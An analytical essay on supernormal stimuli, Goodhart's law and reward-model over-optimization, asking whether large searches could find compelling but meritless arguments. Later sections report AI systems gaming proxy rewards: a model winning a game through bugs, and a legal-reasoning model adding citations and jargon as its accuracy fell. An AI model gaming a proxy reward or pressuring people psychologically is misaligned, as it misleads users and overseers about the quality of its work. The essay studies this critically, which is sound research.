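# Supernormal stimuli and engagement optimization as precedents for optimized ideas

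## What supernormal stimuli are and why they raise a question about ideas

A supernormal stimulus is an object or signal, often artificial, that draws a stronger response from an animal than the thing the animal evolved or learned to respond to. In 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with empty beer bottles by the roadside. The bottles were golden brown like the females and had small bumps near the base, much like those on the females' shells.

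Gwynne and Rentz then laid four such bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles, and six males mounted the bottles in all, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). None let go until the biologists pushed him off. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, gives the usual explanation, that the male mistakes the bottle for a giant female. That is plausible, but the field test included only bottles, and showing that males prefer them would require a test with live females alongside. The beetles' behavior is certainly an example of an evolutionary trap, which is biologists' term for a case in which a once reliable response to a signal now leads an animal into harm. Hummingbirds that mistook the red insulators on electric fences for flowers were caught in the same kind of trap. *Evolution of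 the polycrisis* extends the term to people, with the overconsumption of sugar as an example, and suggests that researchers who speak only of a "mismatch" with modern life may have paid too little attention to the particular signals involved.

A supernormal stimulus fools an animal and also draws a stronger response than the real thing. The distinction matters for ideas too, because arguments that fool some people are far more common than arguments that persuade people more than the sound arguments on the same question do.

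Both kinds of mistake begin with a cue, an easily detected feature that a mind uses as a sign of something valuable but harder to detect. The male beetle cannot test directly for a fertile mate, so he relies on colour and bumps. Relying on cues usually works. *Comparative cognition for conservationists*, a paper on how animals cope with changed surroundings, mentions prey that flee an unfamiliar predator because it resembles a familiar one. But the same habit leads turtles and seabirds to swallow plastic that has the colour, shape and motion of their food. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, a work of philosophy, describes two ways to push a response above its natural level: intensifying a single cue, or combining several cues in one object so that their effects add up. An object that combines cues may provoke a stronger response than nearly anything in nature. Both methods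 can work even when the object is not what the cues normally indicate.

Here, "search" means any process that varies inputs and keeps those with the strongest measured response. Evolution, a firm or a computer program can run one. The beetles' bottle, the most famous example, did not come from a search, because no brewer chose its bumps for their effect on beetles. In that respect it is a poor model for the human examples. The cuckoo chick is a better model because natural selection ran a search over many generations of cuckoos. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, a study of addiction, cites the chick as its example of a supernormal stimulus: it begs so insistently that its foster parents feed it to the detriment of their own young.

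An exploit is an input that raises a response without providing the value that the response normally tracks. The word comes from computing, where it means a way of using a flaw in a program. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes an AI that learns to win a video game through its bugs. It compares this to an AI that is told to produce some outcome in people and discovers that it can do so through hidden psychological pressure.

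For an idea, the value in question is its merit, meaning whether it is true, well supported or worth acting on, regardless of how convincing it feels. A strong response to an idea does not by itself show that the idea lacks merit. A clear textbook proof, for example, may deservedly convince people more firmly than anything a hunter-gatherer ever heard.

### The argument from precedent

With these terms the argument fits into five lines.

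1. Minds judge value by cues, because they usually cannot observe the value itself.
2. A search that rewards the response finds inputs that maximize the cue, whether or not the value comes with it.
3. This has already happened to people, with engineered food, with gambling machines, and with social media feeds that rank posts by the activity they provoke.
4. People also judge arguments by cues, such as how fluent the text is or how expert the speaker seems.
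5. So a strong enough search over arguments should find some that are compelling and have little merit.

Hardly anyone disputes the empirical claim that minds rely on cues. The claim about search is partly statistical, because it depends on how closely cue and value correlate among extreme cases, which may differ between domains. The human precedents are claims about history and behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven. How people judge arguments is a question for experimental psychology.

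The word "so" introduces the analogy, and one can accept everything before it and still doubt that weighing an argument is like tasting a candy bar in the relevant way. Someone tasting a candy bar responds only to the bite in their mouth, while someone weighing an argument can look up a fact, hear the other side, ask a friend who knows the subject, or wait a week. Each of these checks brings in outside information about the argument's merit, and an exploit would have to survive them. But the checks consist largely of more arguments and judgements about whom to believe, so they may share the weakness they are supposed to catch.

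The phrase "strong enough" can also make the conclusion impossible to refute, because any failed search can be dismissed as too weak. In its weakest form, the conclusion is already true, since cults and conspiracy theories have won devoted followers through ordinary human trial and error. The open questions are whether a much larger search would find bad ideas that compel most people rather than a few, or that compel them more than good ideas do, and whether the effect would last once they had talked to someone else.

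### Where the argument came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) argued that consumer products can be supernormal stimuli. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, began with players who had died after days of online gaming without rest, and asked how a product could become that absorbing. His model is the candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers knew. Tastiness was a good guide to nutrition among the foods they ate, but the candy bar lies far outside that range. Buyers can taste sweetness but not healthfulness, so sellers have a stronger incentive to make food sweet than to make it healthy.

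Game companies have a reason to stop short of ruining their players, because a player who loses his job cannot pay his subscription. But Yudkowsky argues that competition still pushes companies to make their games more addictive. A game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers, so each firm has a reason to go a little further than the last, whatever level the industry has reached. These figures are illustrations, and the essay contains no measurement of addictiveness, so the argument is a good conjecture about incentives rather than a finding. Yudkowsky also held that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy, a theory that has since fared badly in large replications.

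Deirdre Barrett's book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) applies the concept to candy, pornography, stuffed animals and war. Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, took it from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who found that birds preferred large painted plaster eggs to their own. She writes that animals meet such stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, whereas people build their own. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) draws a stronger contrast by limiting the animal cases to the laboratory, but the roadside beetles and the cuckoos are counterexamples. The same article notes that supernormal stimuli do not always cause problems, although many of those in the book do.

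Barrett's own summary of *Supernormal Stimuli* lists things that people make for themselves, including sugary drinks, French fries and "diatribes about menacing enemies". A diatribe consists of words and has a conclusion, so Barrett already had one example of an idea as a supernormal stimulus, though she treats it as a trigger for an instinct rather than an argument that a listener weighs. Her chapter on intellectual pursuits is less relevant than its title suggests. According to *Curb Your Darwinism*, Poe's critical review of the book, the chapter is about the appetite for novel and challenging problems, and a person can be hooked on puzzles without believing anything false.

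Poe's main scientific complaint is that Barrett explains present instincts by life on an ancestral savannah that nobody has observed, so her explanations remain hypotheses. He is right, but this weakens her history more than it weakens the argument from precedent. A search, such as a firm keeping whatever sells, can exploit any response people have now, whether they evolved it on the savannah or learned it at school.

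Later writers extended the concept from goods to messages. Hendlin (2018) argued that advertising excites an instinct and then offers to satisfy it with a product that doesn't. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, proposed that extreme moral content online may act on attention as fast food acts on appetite. People report more outrage at immoral acts they learn of online than at those they witness in person, and posts with moral and emotional words are shared more. The psychologists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen had objected to this kind of explanation, arguing that people are about as hostile offline as online and that the internet only makes hostile people easier to see. Robertson and colleagues reply that the added visibility is itself the change, because it exposes everyone to more hostility than they meet in daily life. That seems a fair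 reply about exposure. But all this evidence is about what people look at and share, and it leaves open whether they come to agree with it.

In 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that people might accept arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, much as an image classifier can misread a doctored picture. Barrett advises people to trust their instincts less and their intellect more, which makes sense for candy because reasoning is separate from appetite and can overrule it. If Dai is right, her advice is less useful against bad arguments that appeal to reasoning itself, and it is much less clear what people should rely on instead.

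Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a more recent and more general form of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They treat ideas as variants that compete to spread, and they expect AI to generate and test these variants far faster than people can. Their precedent is A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of something to different groups of users and keeps the one that does better. They write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that AI could explore the possibilities more systematically and find more compelling conspiracy theories or more absolutist moral frameworks. They give the precedent only half a sentence and cite no source for it, as is common in this literature.

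### Five questions to put to each case

The argument makes a beer bottle, a candy bar and a conspiracy theory sound more alike than they are. The important differences are in what the searcher measures, how fast feedback arrives, how freely the searcher can vary the inputs, who is harmed, and what resistance develops.

The measure comes first because a search can only improve what it records. A game company may record hours of play, a website may record clicks, and a political campaign may record the share of people who agree with a statement after reading a leaflet. These measures are not interchangeable, because people share stories they don't believe and click on headlines that annoy them. A method that has become very good at producing clicks may therefore have improved little at producing conviction.

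A faster process fits more rounds of variation and selection into a year. The cuckoo gets one round per generation, while a busy website can finish a test within hours. Speed also matters because a process that relies on quick feedback misses slow effects. A candy bar gives pleasure at once, but the damage to health takes decades, so such a process responds only to the pleasure. A bad argument may follow the same pattern if people agree with it today and the consequences of acting on it appear much later.

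The features that make an argument convincing are hard to separate from its merit. A confectioner can add sugar and leave out the vitamins because they are separate ingredients, but if a writer makes a premise more exciting, it may contradict what the reader knows and become less convincing. This may limit the freedom to vary inputs, which seems to be where ideas are most exposed to optimization because rewording a sentence takes almost no effort. Experiments can measure how much a text's persuasive features can be strengthened while keeping it accurate.

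Yudkowsky's limit on addictive games works only where the seller suffers when the customer does. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar limit for culture, where ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. This limit is stronger for some false beliefs than for others. A farmer who is wrong about his soil loses a crop, but a voter who is wrong about trade policy is hardly affected by the error, because one vote almost never decides an election. False beliefs like the voter's can spread a long way before anything stops them.

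Finally, resistance can come from the victim or from someone else. No one has reported any resistance among the beetles. KUNC says, without giving a source, that the brewers removed the bumps once they learned of the damage, and that the males then lost interest. People, however, can take precautions. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay had never bought World of Warcraft because he suspected he would become addicted, and another pointed to economic models in which such precautions are enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the wariness that societies slowly acquired towards spam and online radicalization as cultural "antibodies", and warns that faster search would leave less time to acquire them.

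Ideas are also harder to guard against. Someone who knows that candy tempts him can recognize the temptation and avoid the candy store on his walk home. But a person convinced by a bad argument doesn't feel tempted. He thinks he has learned something, so he sees no reason to keep away from it.

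## Animal experiments and why responses overshoot

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent responds by bringing up half-digested food. In a study published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and his co-worker Perdeck held model gull heads in front of chicks and varied them slightly between tests to see what the chicks were responding to. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, even though it did not look like a gull.

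Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on this result. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, ran one on a closely related gull. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and showed each of them the rod, a card model of a gull's head in profile, and a card model of the head from below. In thirty seconds the chicks gave the rod 21.7 pecks on average, the profile 17.1 and the view from below 16.2. So the effect is real, but the rod received about 27% more pecks than the painted card profile, a smaller difference than the experiment's fame might suggest.

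The model of the bill seen from below was included to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation. They thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill from underneath, where it looks narrow and the red patch looks long, and that the rod exaggerates this view. If so, the model of the underside should have done better than the profile, but it didn't.

Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the card head one at a time, with 22 other chicks. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. Doubling the length of the bill or making it thin barely changed this (11.1 and 10.5 pecks), but a red bill drew 13.9 and a bill with white bands 17.1. The complete rod drew 20.9, or 10.5 more than the plain head, which is close to the sum of the four separate gains, about 11. Ethologists call this additive effect heterogeneous summation. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their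 Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes it in grayling butterflies, whose males chase a dark paper model more readily than a white one. Making the white model flutter can compensate for its color.

Combining these features seems to increase pecking only up to a limit. In another test, a head with a long, red, banded bill of ordinary thickness drew as many pecks as the rod. The chicks also pecked most at rods of intermediate thickness. Rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres drew 18.6 pecks, compared with 13.3 for a 1-millimetre rod and 15.7 for a 12-millimetre one.

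The white bands were the strongest single feature, although no gull has them on its bill. An experimenter who only exaggerated the parent's real features would have missed them. Ross-Smith suspects that they look like food, since parents bring young chicks reddish, segmented worms. An earlier study by Conover and Miller fits this idea, because chicks called to model heads, as they do near a parent, but pecked at rods in near silence. If she is right, the rod is more an exaggerated worm than an exaggerated bill, and the famous comparison is between two different things that a chick wants. She could not rule out that white bands on red simply happen to excite a chick's visual system.

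### What happened to Tinbergen's data

Tinbergen's best-known chick experiment was an earlier one on the colour of the patch, and textbooks simplify its history. A German ornithologist, Goethe, had already shown chicks one stuffed gull's head with its red patch and another with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks pecked 66 times at the first and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen then tried patches of several colours, and the usual account is that red drew the most pecks.

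In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks pecked most at the model with a black patch. According to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), he later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. His suspicion was reasonable, and at that stage he was open about it. But he later described an experiment in which every model appeared equally often, which he never carried out. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, where Tinbergen had worked, traced the changes in a separate essay and found that each successive account moved further from the original data. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) compares the process to the children's game of telephone.

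Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, recalls that after the discovery, students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the experiment. They used replicas of the old models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, red again did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept their ranking. Tinbergen's guess was therefore correct, but his later books did not disclose that it was a guess.

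The replication concerns the natural patch, so it doesn't change the evidence for the rod. It also found that the chicks lost interest disproportionately fast in the model they saw most often. Any search that tests only first reactions will therefore overrate a stimulus that loses its effect with repeated exposure.

### Eggs and sticklebacks

Gulls will sit on almost anything rounded. Tinbergen found that he could vary the size and colour of a dummy egg very widely before a herring gull refused it. Red was an exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. A red wooden egg of normal shape triggered both sitting and rejection. The bird would begin to sit down, see the colour and peck at the egg, repeatedly. If she managed to sit, she settled, because she could feel the egg but no longer see it.

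Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends continued this work with Rudolf Drent and others over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999) reports that they offered the gulls dummies in pairs and recorded which one each bird chose, a stricter procedure than Tinbergen's. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred painted fakes, along with square and giant eggs, and reports that shape and size mattered far more to the gulls than colour or spots. Oystercatchers and greylag geese also respond more strongly to certain dummy eggs than to real ones.

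An oversized egg is a cleaner example than the rod because it exaggerates a cue that carries information. Lundberg and Vaisanen (1979), in *Selective Correlation of Egg Size with Chick in the Black-headed Gull*, cite studies of herring gulls and common terns in which chicks from larger eggs survived better. They add that older mothers may lay larger eggs, so size might be a sign of the mother's age and not an advantage in itself. Either way, a gull that favoured the largest egg in her nest would rarely have made a mistake, because no gull can lay an egg too big to be worth sitting on.

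The stickleback experiments often appear in the same list, but they are good evidence only for the weaker claim that a few cues trigger most of the response. In spring the male's belly turns red and he drives other males from his territory. Tinbergen put models into more than twenty occupied territories, and the owners attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than accurate ones without the red. Males also courted a rough dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, more than a real dead fish with a flat one. These results do not show that males would court a dummy more than a live female with a swollen belly, and Tinbergen insisted that experimenters should compare their best model with the living animal.

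### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar overshoot, called peak shift, in animals with learned preferences. If an animal gets food for responding to one stimulus but not to a slightly different one, it often responds most strongly to a new stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones, in *Generalization of color by chickens*, studied peak shift in poultry chicks that had learned to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses it to explain caricature. The cartoonist works out how Richard Nixon's face differs from the average man's and exaggerates the differences, which makes the drawing look more like Nixon than he did himself.

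The standard explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in the 1930s, needs only two curves. Reward builds up a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded value and weaker for values further away. The lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded value. The animal's response is the difference between the two. If the rewarded value is 5 and the unrewarded value is 4, the response to a stimulus x might be

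exp(−(x−5)²/8) − 0.5·exp(−(x−4)²/8)

| Stimulus x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unrewarded) | 0.882 | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| 5.6 (never met before) | 0.956 | 0.363 | 0.593 |
| 8 (never met before) | 0.325 | 0.068 | 0.257 |

The peak is near 5.6. At 5, the excitation curve is at its top and therefore flat, while the inhibition curve is already falling, so a small step to the right reduces excitation very little and inhibition a good deal. The animal has learned nothing false about 4 or 5, but it has no experience of 5.6, where the two curves happen to add up to more.

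In this example, the peak response is about 6% stronger than the response to the rewarded value, and by 8 the response has fallen to less than half the response to the rewarded value. The shift also depends on how similar the two training stimuli are. If the unrewarded value moves from 4 to 0, the peak moves back to about 5.1. A rat should show the shift after learning to tell a 1,000-hertz tone from a 950-hertz one, but not after learning to tell it from a 500-hertz one.

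Natural selection can have the same effect as training. Gulls that wasted a season sitting on small pebbles would have left fewer offspring, so selection favored gulls that avoided small objects, but there was no similar selection against sitting on enormous ones.

### How far the overshoot goes

Biologists have explained supernormal responses in several ways. The simplest explanation is an open-ended preference, such as "the bigger the better", that never needed an upper limit. Another is sensory bias, in which an animal's senses favour a signal by accident or because it matters for something else, such as finding food. A third is generalization, the process behind peak shift, in which responses to familiar things extend to new ones.

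These explanations differ on how far a search could push a response. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans and found two typical patterns. When a stimulus becomes more intense, such as a sound getting louder, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one. When the change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, the response peaks close to a familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. They found the same patterns in learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

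On this view, an open-ended preference is generalization along a scale of intensity, so the two explanations are compatible. Sensory bias is harder to explain as generalization, because some animals prefer features that their own species lacks. Females of the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer calls with an extra note at the end, though their males never add one. Female least auklets, small seabirds, prefer males that experimenters have given a crest, though no male of the species grows one. The response to the white bands on the rod may also reflect sensory bias. Generalization seems to best explain why a response overshoots along a familiar dimension, but it would not have led anyone to predict the frogs' preference for an extra note.

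Finding such a feature takes many attempts, because most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response (Ghirlanda and Enquist, *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*). If arguments behave in a similar way, the effect of changing a text depends on whether the changed feature acts like loudness or like a rearrangement. A confident tone might act like loudness and the choice of an illustration like a rearrangement, but this is a guess.

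### Why evolution leaves gaps, and when it closes them

A preference does an animal no harm if nothing exploits it. Wild gull chicks do not encounter red knitting needles, which Ross-Smith used to make her rods, so a chick that would ignore them has no advantage over one that would peck at them.

Gull parents could exploit the gap by evolving white bands, but they haven't. Ross-Smith suggests that frantic pecking would waste a chick's energy and might keep its attention on the bill when it should be eating. The red patch also indicates the parent's health to its mate, which white bands might not do. Arctic terns show a similar gap. Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked less at a plain red beak, the adults' colour in the breeding season, than at one with the black tip that adults have in winter. Parents and chicks both gain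 if the chick feeds well, so neither has much reason to push the other's response to its maximum.

A cuckoo has no such reason for restraint. Its chick begs insistently and has a large, colourful gape, although Ross-Smith notes that one study disputes calling it a supernormal stimulus. Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo chick about as much food as they would bring a whole brood of their own, so it gets more than a single warbler chick would, but not more than a brood.

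Selection can correct an overshooting response when it causes heavy and regular losses, provided that some individuals already resist the stimulus and pass that resistance on. Beer bottles are probably too recent for the beetles to have evolved much resistance. Learning works faster. Ross-Smith found that, among gull chicks that had spent time with their parents, older ones pecked less at flat models and more at realistic heads, presumably because they had learned what a parent looks like.

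Cuckoo hosts have had time to evolve defences. Many learn what their own eggs look like when they first breed, and later throw out eggs that look different. This favours cuckoo eggs that resemble the host's, and several lineages of cuckoo now lay close copies. A host strict enough to reject a good copy will sometimes throw out one of her own eggs.

Yet many of the same hosts will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size. The biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993. A host that learns what her eggs look like from her first clutch sees mostly her own, even if one is a cuckoo's. But a young cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches, so a host with a cuckoo in her first nest sees no other chick. If she learned from that brood what her young should look like, she would accept cuckoos and reject her own chicks for the rest of her life.

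## How selecting on a cue separates it from value

A gull's preference for large eggs misleads her only when a biologist widens the range of sizes by adding a giant dummy egg. A small statistical model shows how a wider range of options, or a more intensive search through them, can separate a cue from the value it stands for.

Each input has a value V and a cue C = V + N, where N is whatever affects the cue without adding value. The search draws n inputs at random and keeps the one with the highest C, which engineers call best-of-n selection. A firm does the same thing when it tests several advertisements and keeps the one that produces the most sales. For an argument, V would be its merit, C how convincing readers find it, and N the effect of everything else, such as a confident tone.

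Suppose V and N are independent, each follows a standard normal curve (average 0, standard deviation 1), and n is 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from such a curve averages about 3.24, by the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. C has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's cue averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and N contribute equally to that on average, so the winner's value averages about 2.3. Selecting on V directly would yield an input worth about 3.24 on average.

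If N has a standard deviation of 3 instead, the winner's cue rises to about 10.2 and its value falls to about 1.0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the winner's expected cue divides between value and noise in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are 1 and 9, so V makes up about a tenth of the winner's cue.

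With a million inputs instead of a thousand, the winner's value rises from 2.3 to 3.4 in the first case and from 1.0 to 1.5 in the second. Under these assumptions, searching more inputs never makes the winner worse on average, so an exploit requires more than ordinary noise in the cue. The winner's value is lower than its cue suggests, but it is still a better choice than an input picked at random.

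### When the error has heavy tails

Selecting on a cue can separate it from value when the cue's error occasionally takes enormous values. Suppose the cue C is the sum of value V and error N, and C is 6. If V and N are both standard normal, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a V of 0 and an N of 6, because a normal curve falls off so fast. But if both curves fall off only as exp(−√|x|), the uneven split is about 2.8 times as likely as the even one. The highest cue then tends to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and if the error has the heavier tail, it will come almost entirely from error.

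*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a precise version of this, in which the expected V of the selected inputs returns to the average for all inputs as the required cue rises. The proof assumes that V and N are independent and that V has a finite average. N must be "subexponential", which means roughly that when the sum of two draws is huge, one draw nearly always accounts for most of it. N's tail must also be sufficiently heavier than V's: for some power p above 1, the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p, must become negligible beside the chance that N exceeds t as t grows. If instead N's tail is lighter than any exponential curve and V has no upper limit, the expected V of the selected inputs grows without limit.

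"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the average, as a reader objected in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier and less technical account of this work. Such a search is wasted effort, but it does no harm. The outcome also depends on which tail is heavier. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, as the germ theory of disease was, a hard search for convincing ideas might well find them.

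The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Another reader pointed out that an expert's opinion of a proposal normally tracks its quality, but that a proposal full of clever manipulation would break this relationship in a way unlike random noise. In an example from the same discussion, V is standard normal, and N has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The judge scores the best inputs, those with V above 1, without error. Yet a large search almost never chooses one, because noise can raise the scores of only the mediocre inputs.

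Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the possible outcomes for inputs whose value has an upper limit.

| Error N | Winner's value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t or Pareto (heavy tails) | Returns to the average, often after an early rise |
| Normal, with the widest spread among the worst inputs | Can end below the average |

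The last row seems the most worrying for arguments. A writer with a weak case has more reason to work on the presentation than one who can simply present good evidence, so N may well vary most where merit is lowest. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the search failed even though the cue ranked inputs with 83% accuracy.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. His remark grew into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

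The regressional form is the V + N model with ordinary noise. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that the best player was only 6'3", and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to deal with, because Bayes' theorem can correct the estimate. Someone who sees a cue of 4.6 and knows that V and N have equal variance should expect a value of 2.3. Correcting the estimate, however, doesn't recover the better input that the search passed over.

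In the extremal form, selection pushes the cue into a range where its usual relationship to value no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The gull's giant egg and Yudkowsky's candy bar are also examples.

Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise her pupils' recorded grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything.

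The adversarial form involves someone else with their own goals. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A writer who adds footnotes because readers trust footnotes does something similar. A program that tries variants blindly has no such intent, but it can reach the extremal form just by keeping whatever scores highest.

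### What happens when programs optimize against a reward model

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, which are programs that learn to predict how people will respond to a text. Developers use them to choose a language model's outputs or to train the model, and a few researchers have built some that predict persuasion. The usual problem is over-optimization, in which the predicted score keeps rising while real quality falls.

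Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected texts by the small models' scores and checked them against the large one. The true score first rose and then fell, and for best-of-n selection it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the language model's usual ones. The peak is at d = α/2β. For best-of-n selection, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using searches of up to 1,000 texts and then tested it with one of 60,000, which makes it more than a curve fitted after the fact.

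Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form. A reward model may learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

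With a better judge, a search can go further before it does harm, but the gains come slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models as judges, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and searched up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best true score a search could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but proportional growth fitted badly. Their theory implies that the right amount of search depends on how much the judge has learned.

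In practice, selecting responses by a reward model's score lowers accuracy in some settings but not others. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of them, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as accurate as the average response. The other six were all in code generation. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one cut the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also shows cases in mathematics and general knowledge where large searches lowered accuracy.

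Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models and found mostly light ones, which is mildly reassuring. But the scores alone are a poor guide to which pairings will fail. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores did not predict failure, whereas ranking accuracy predicted it about as well as their own measure of the tail. Both ranking accuracy and their tail measure require someone to know which answers are right.

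The case most like an optimized argument comes from law. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model that its developers trained on a proxy reward for legal reasoning. As the reward rose, the answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. N rose while V fell, but programs produced the scores, so the result doesn't show whether a lawyer would have found the new answers more convincing.

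### What decides between a better input and an exploit

Much also depends on what the search can vary. If it can change the facts in an argument as well as the wording, some of the gain will be in merit. But an advertiser has usually fixed the conclusion before the search begins. When V is the same for every candidate, selection can only raise N, whatever the shape of its tail. This is harmless for a good product and may even help buyers notice it, but when the product is bad, the search selects the most convincing available form of a bad idea.

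The amount of search matters most when exploits are rare. Suppose V and N are standard normal as before, but one input in 10,000 is an exploit, which adds 20 to the cue regardless of the input's value.

| Inputs searched | Chance of meeting an exploit | Winner's average V | Winner's average V if no exploits existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
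| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 1.8 | 3.4 |

A trial with 100 inputs would reveal nothing wrong, but a search of 10,000 would usually select an exploit. The late recovery occurs because a search of a million inputs finds about a hundred exploits and chooses among them partly by value. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the search size n reaches about 1/δ, so no finite test can certify a much larger search.

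A small search does not, however, protect against exploits that are common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a toy problem with five possible outputs. When the cue overrated rare bad outputs, best-of-n selection first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. When the cue overrated an output that was already common, even a method that could shift the outputs only within narrow bounds reduced the true reward to 0.04.

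*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about capable AI agents. It proves that strongly optimizing a fixed and poorly informed goal can leave things much worse than not optimizing, though the right limited amount of optimization helps. The proof assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal to the extreme is usually disastrous. That is plausible for an agent acting in the world, but I see no reason to assume it of a search for convincing essays, where the typical failure may be an essay that is merely wrong.

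That result assumes a fixed judge, but some judges learn from their mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model between rounds of search should reduce the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time. However, the judge must first find out which winners were bad, and someone like the voter who is wrong about trade policy may never do so.

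None of this proves that exploits exist among arguments, or in any other particular domain, because the model's conclusions depend on the distribution it assumes for N. If N has light tails among arguments and varies no more for bad arguments than for good ones, even an enormous search would keep finding arguments of above-average merit.

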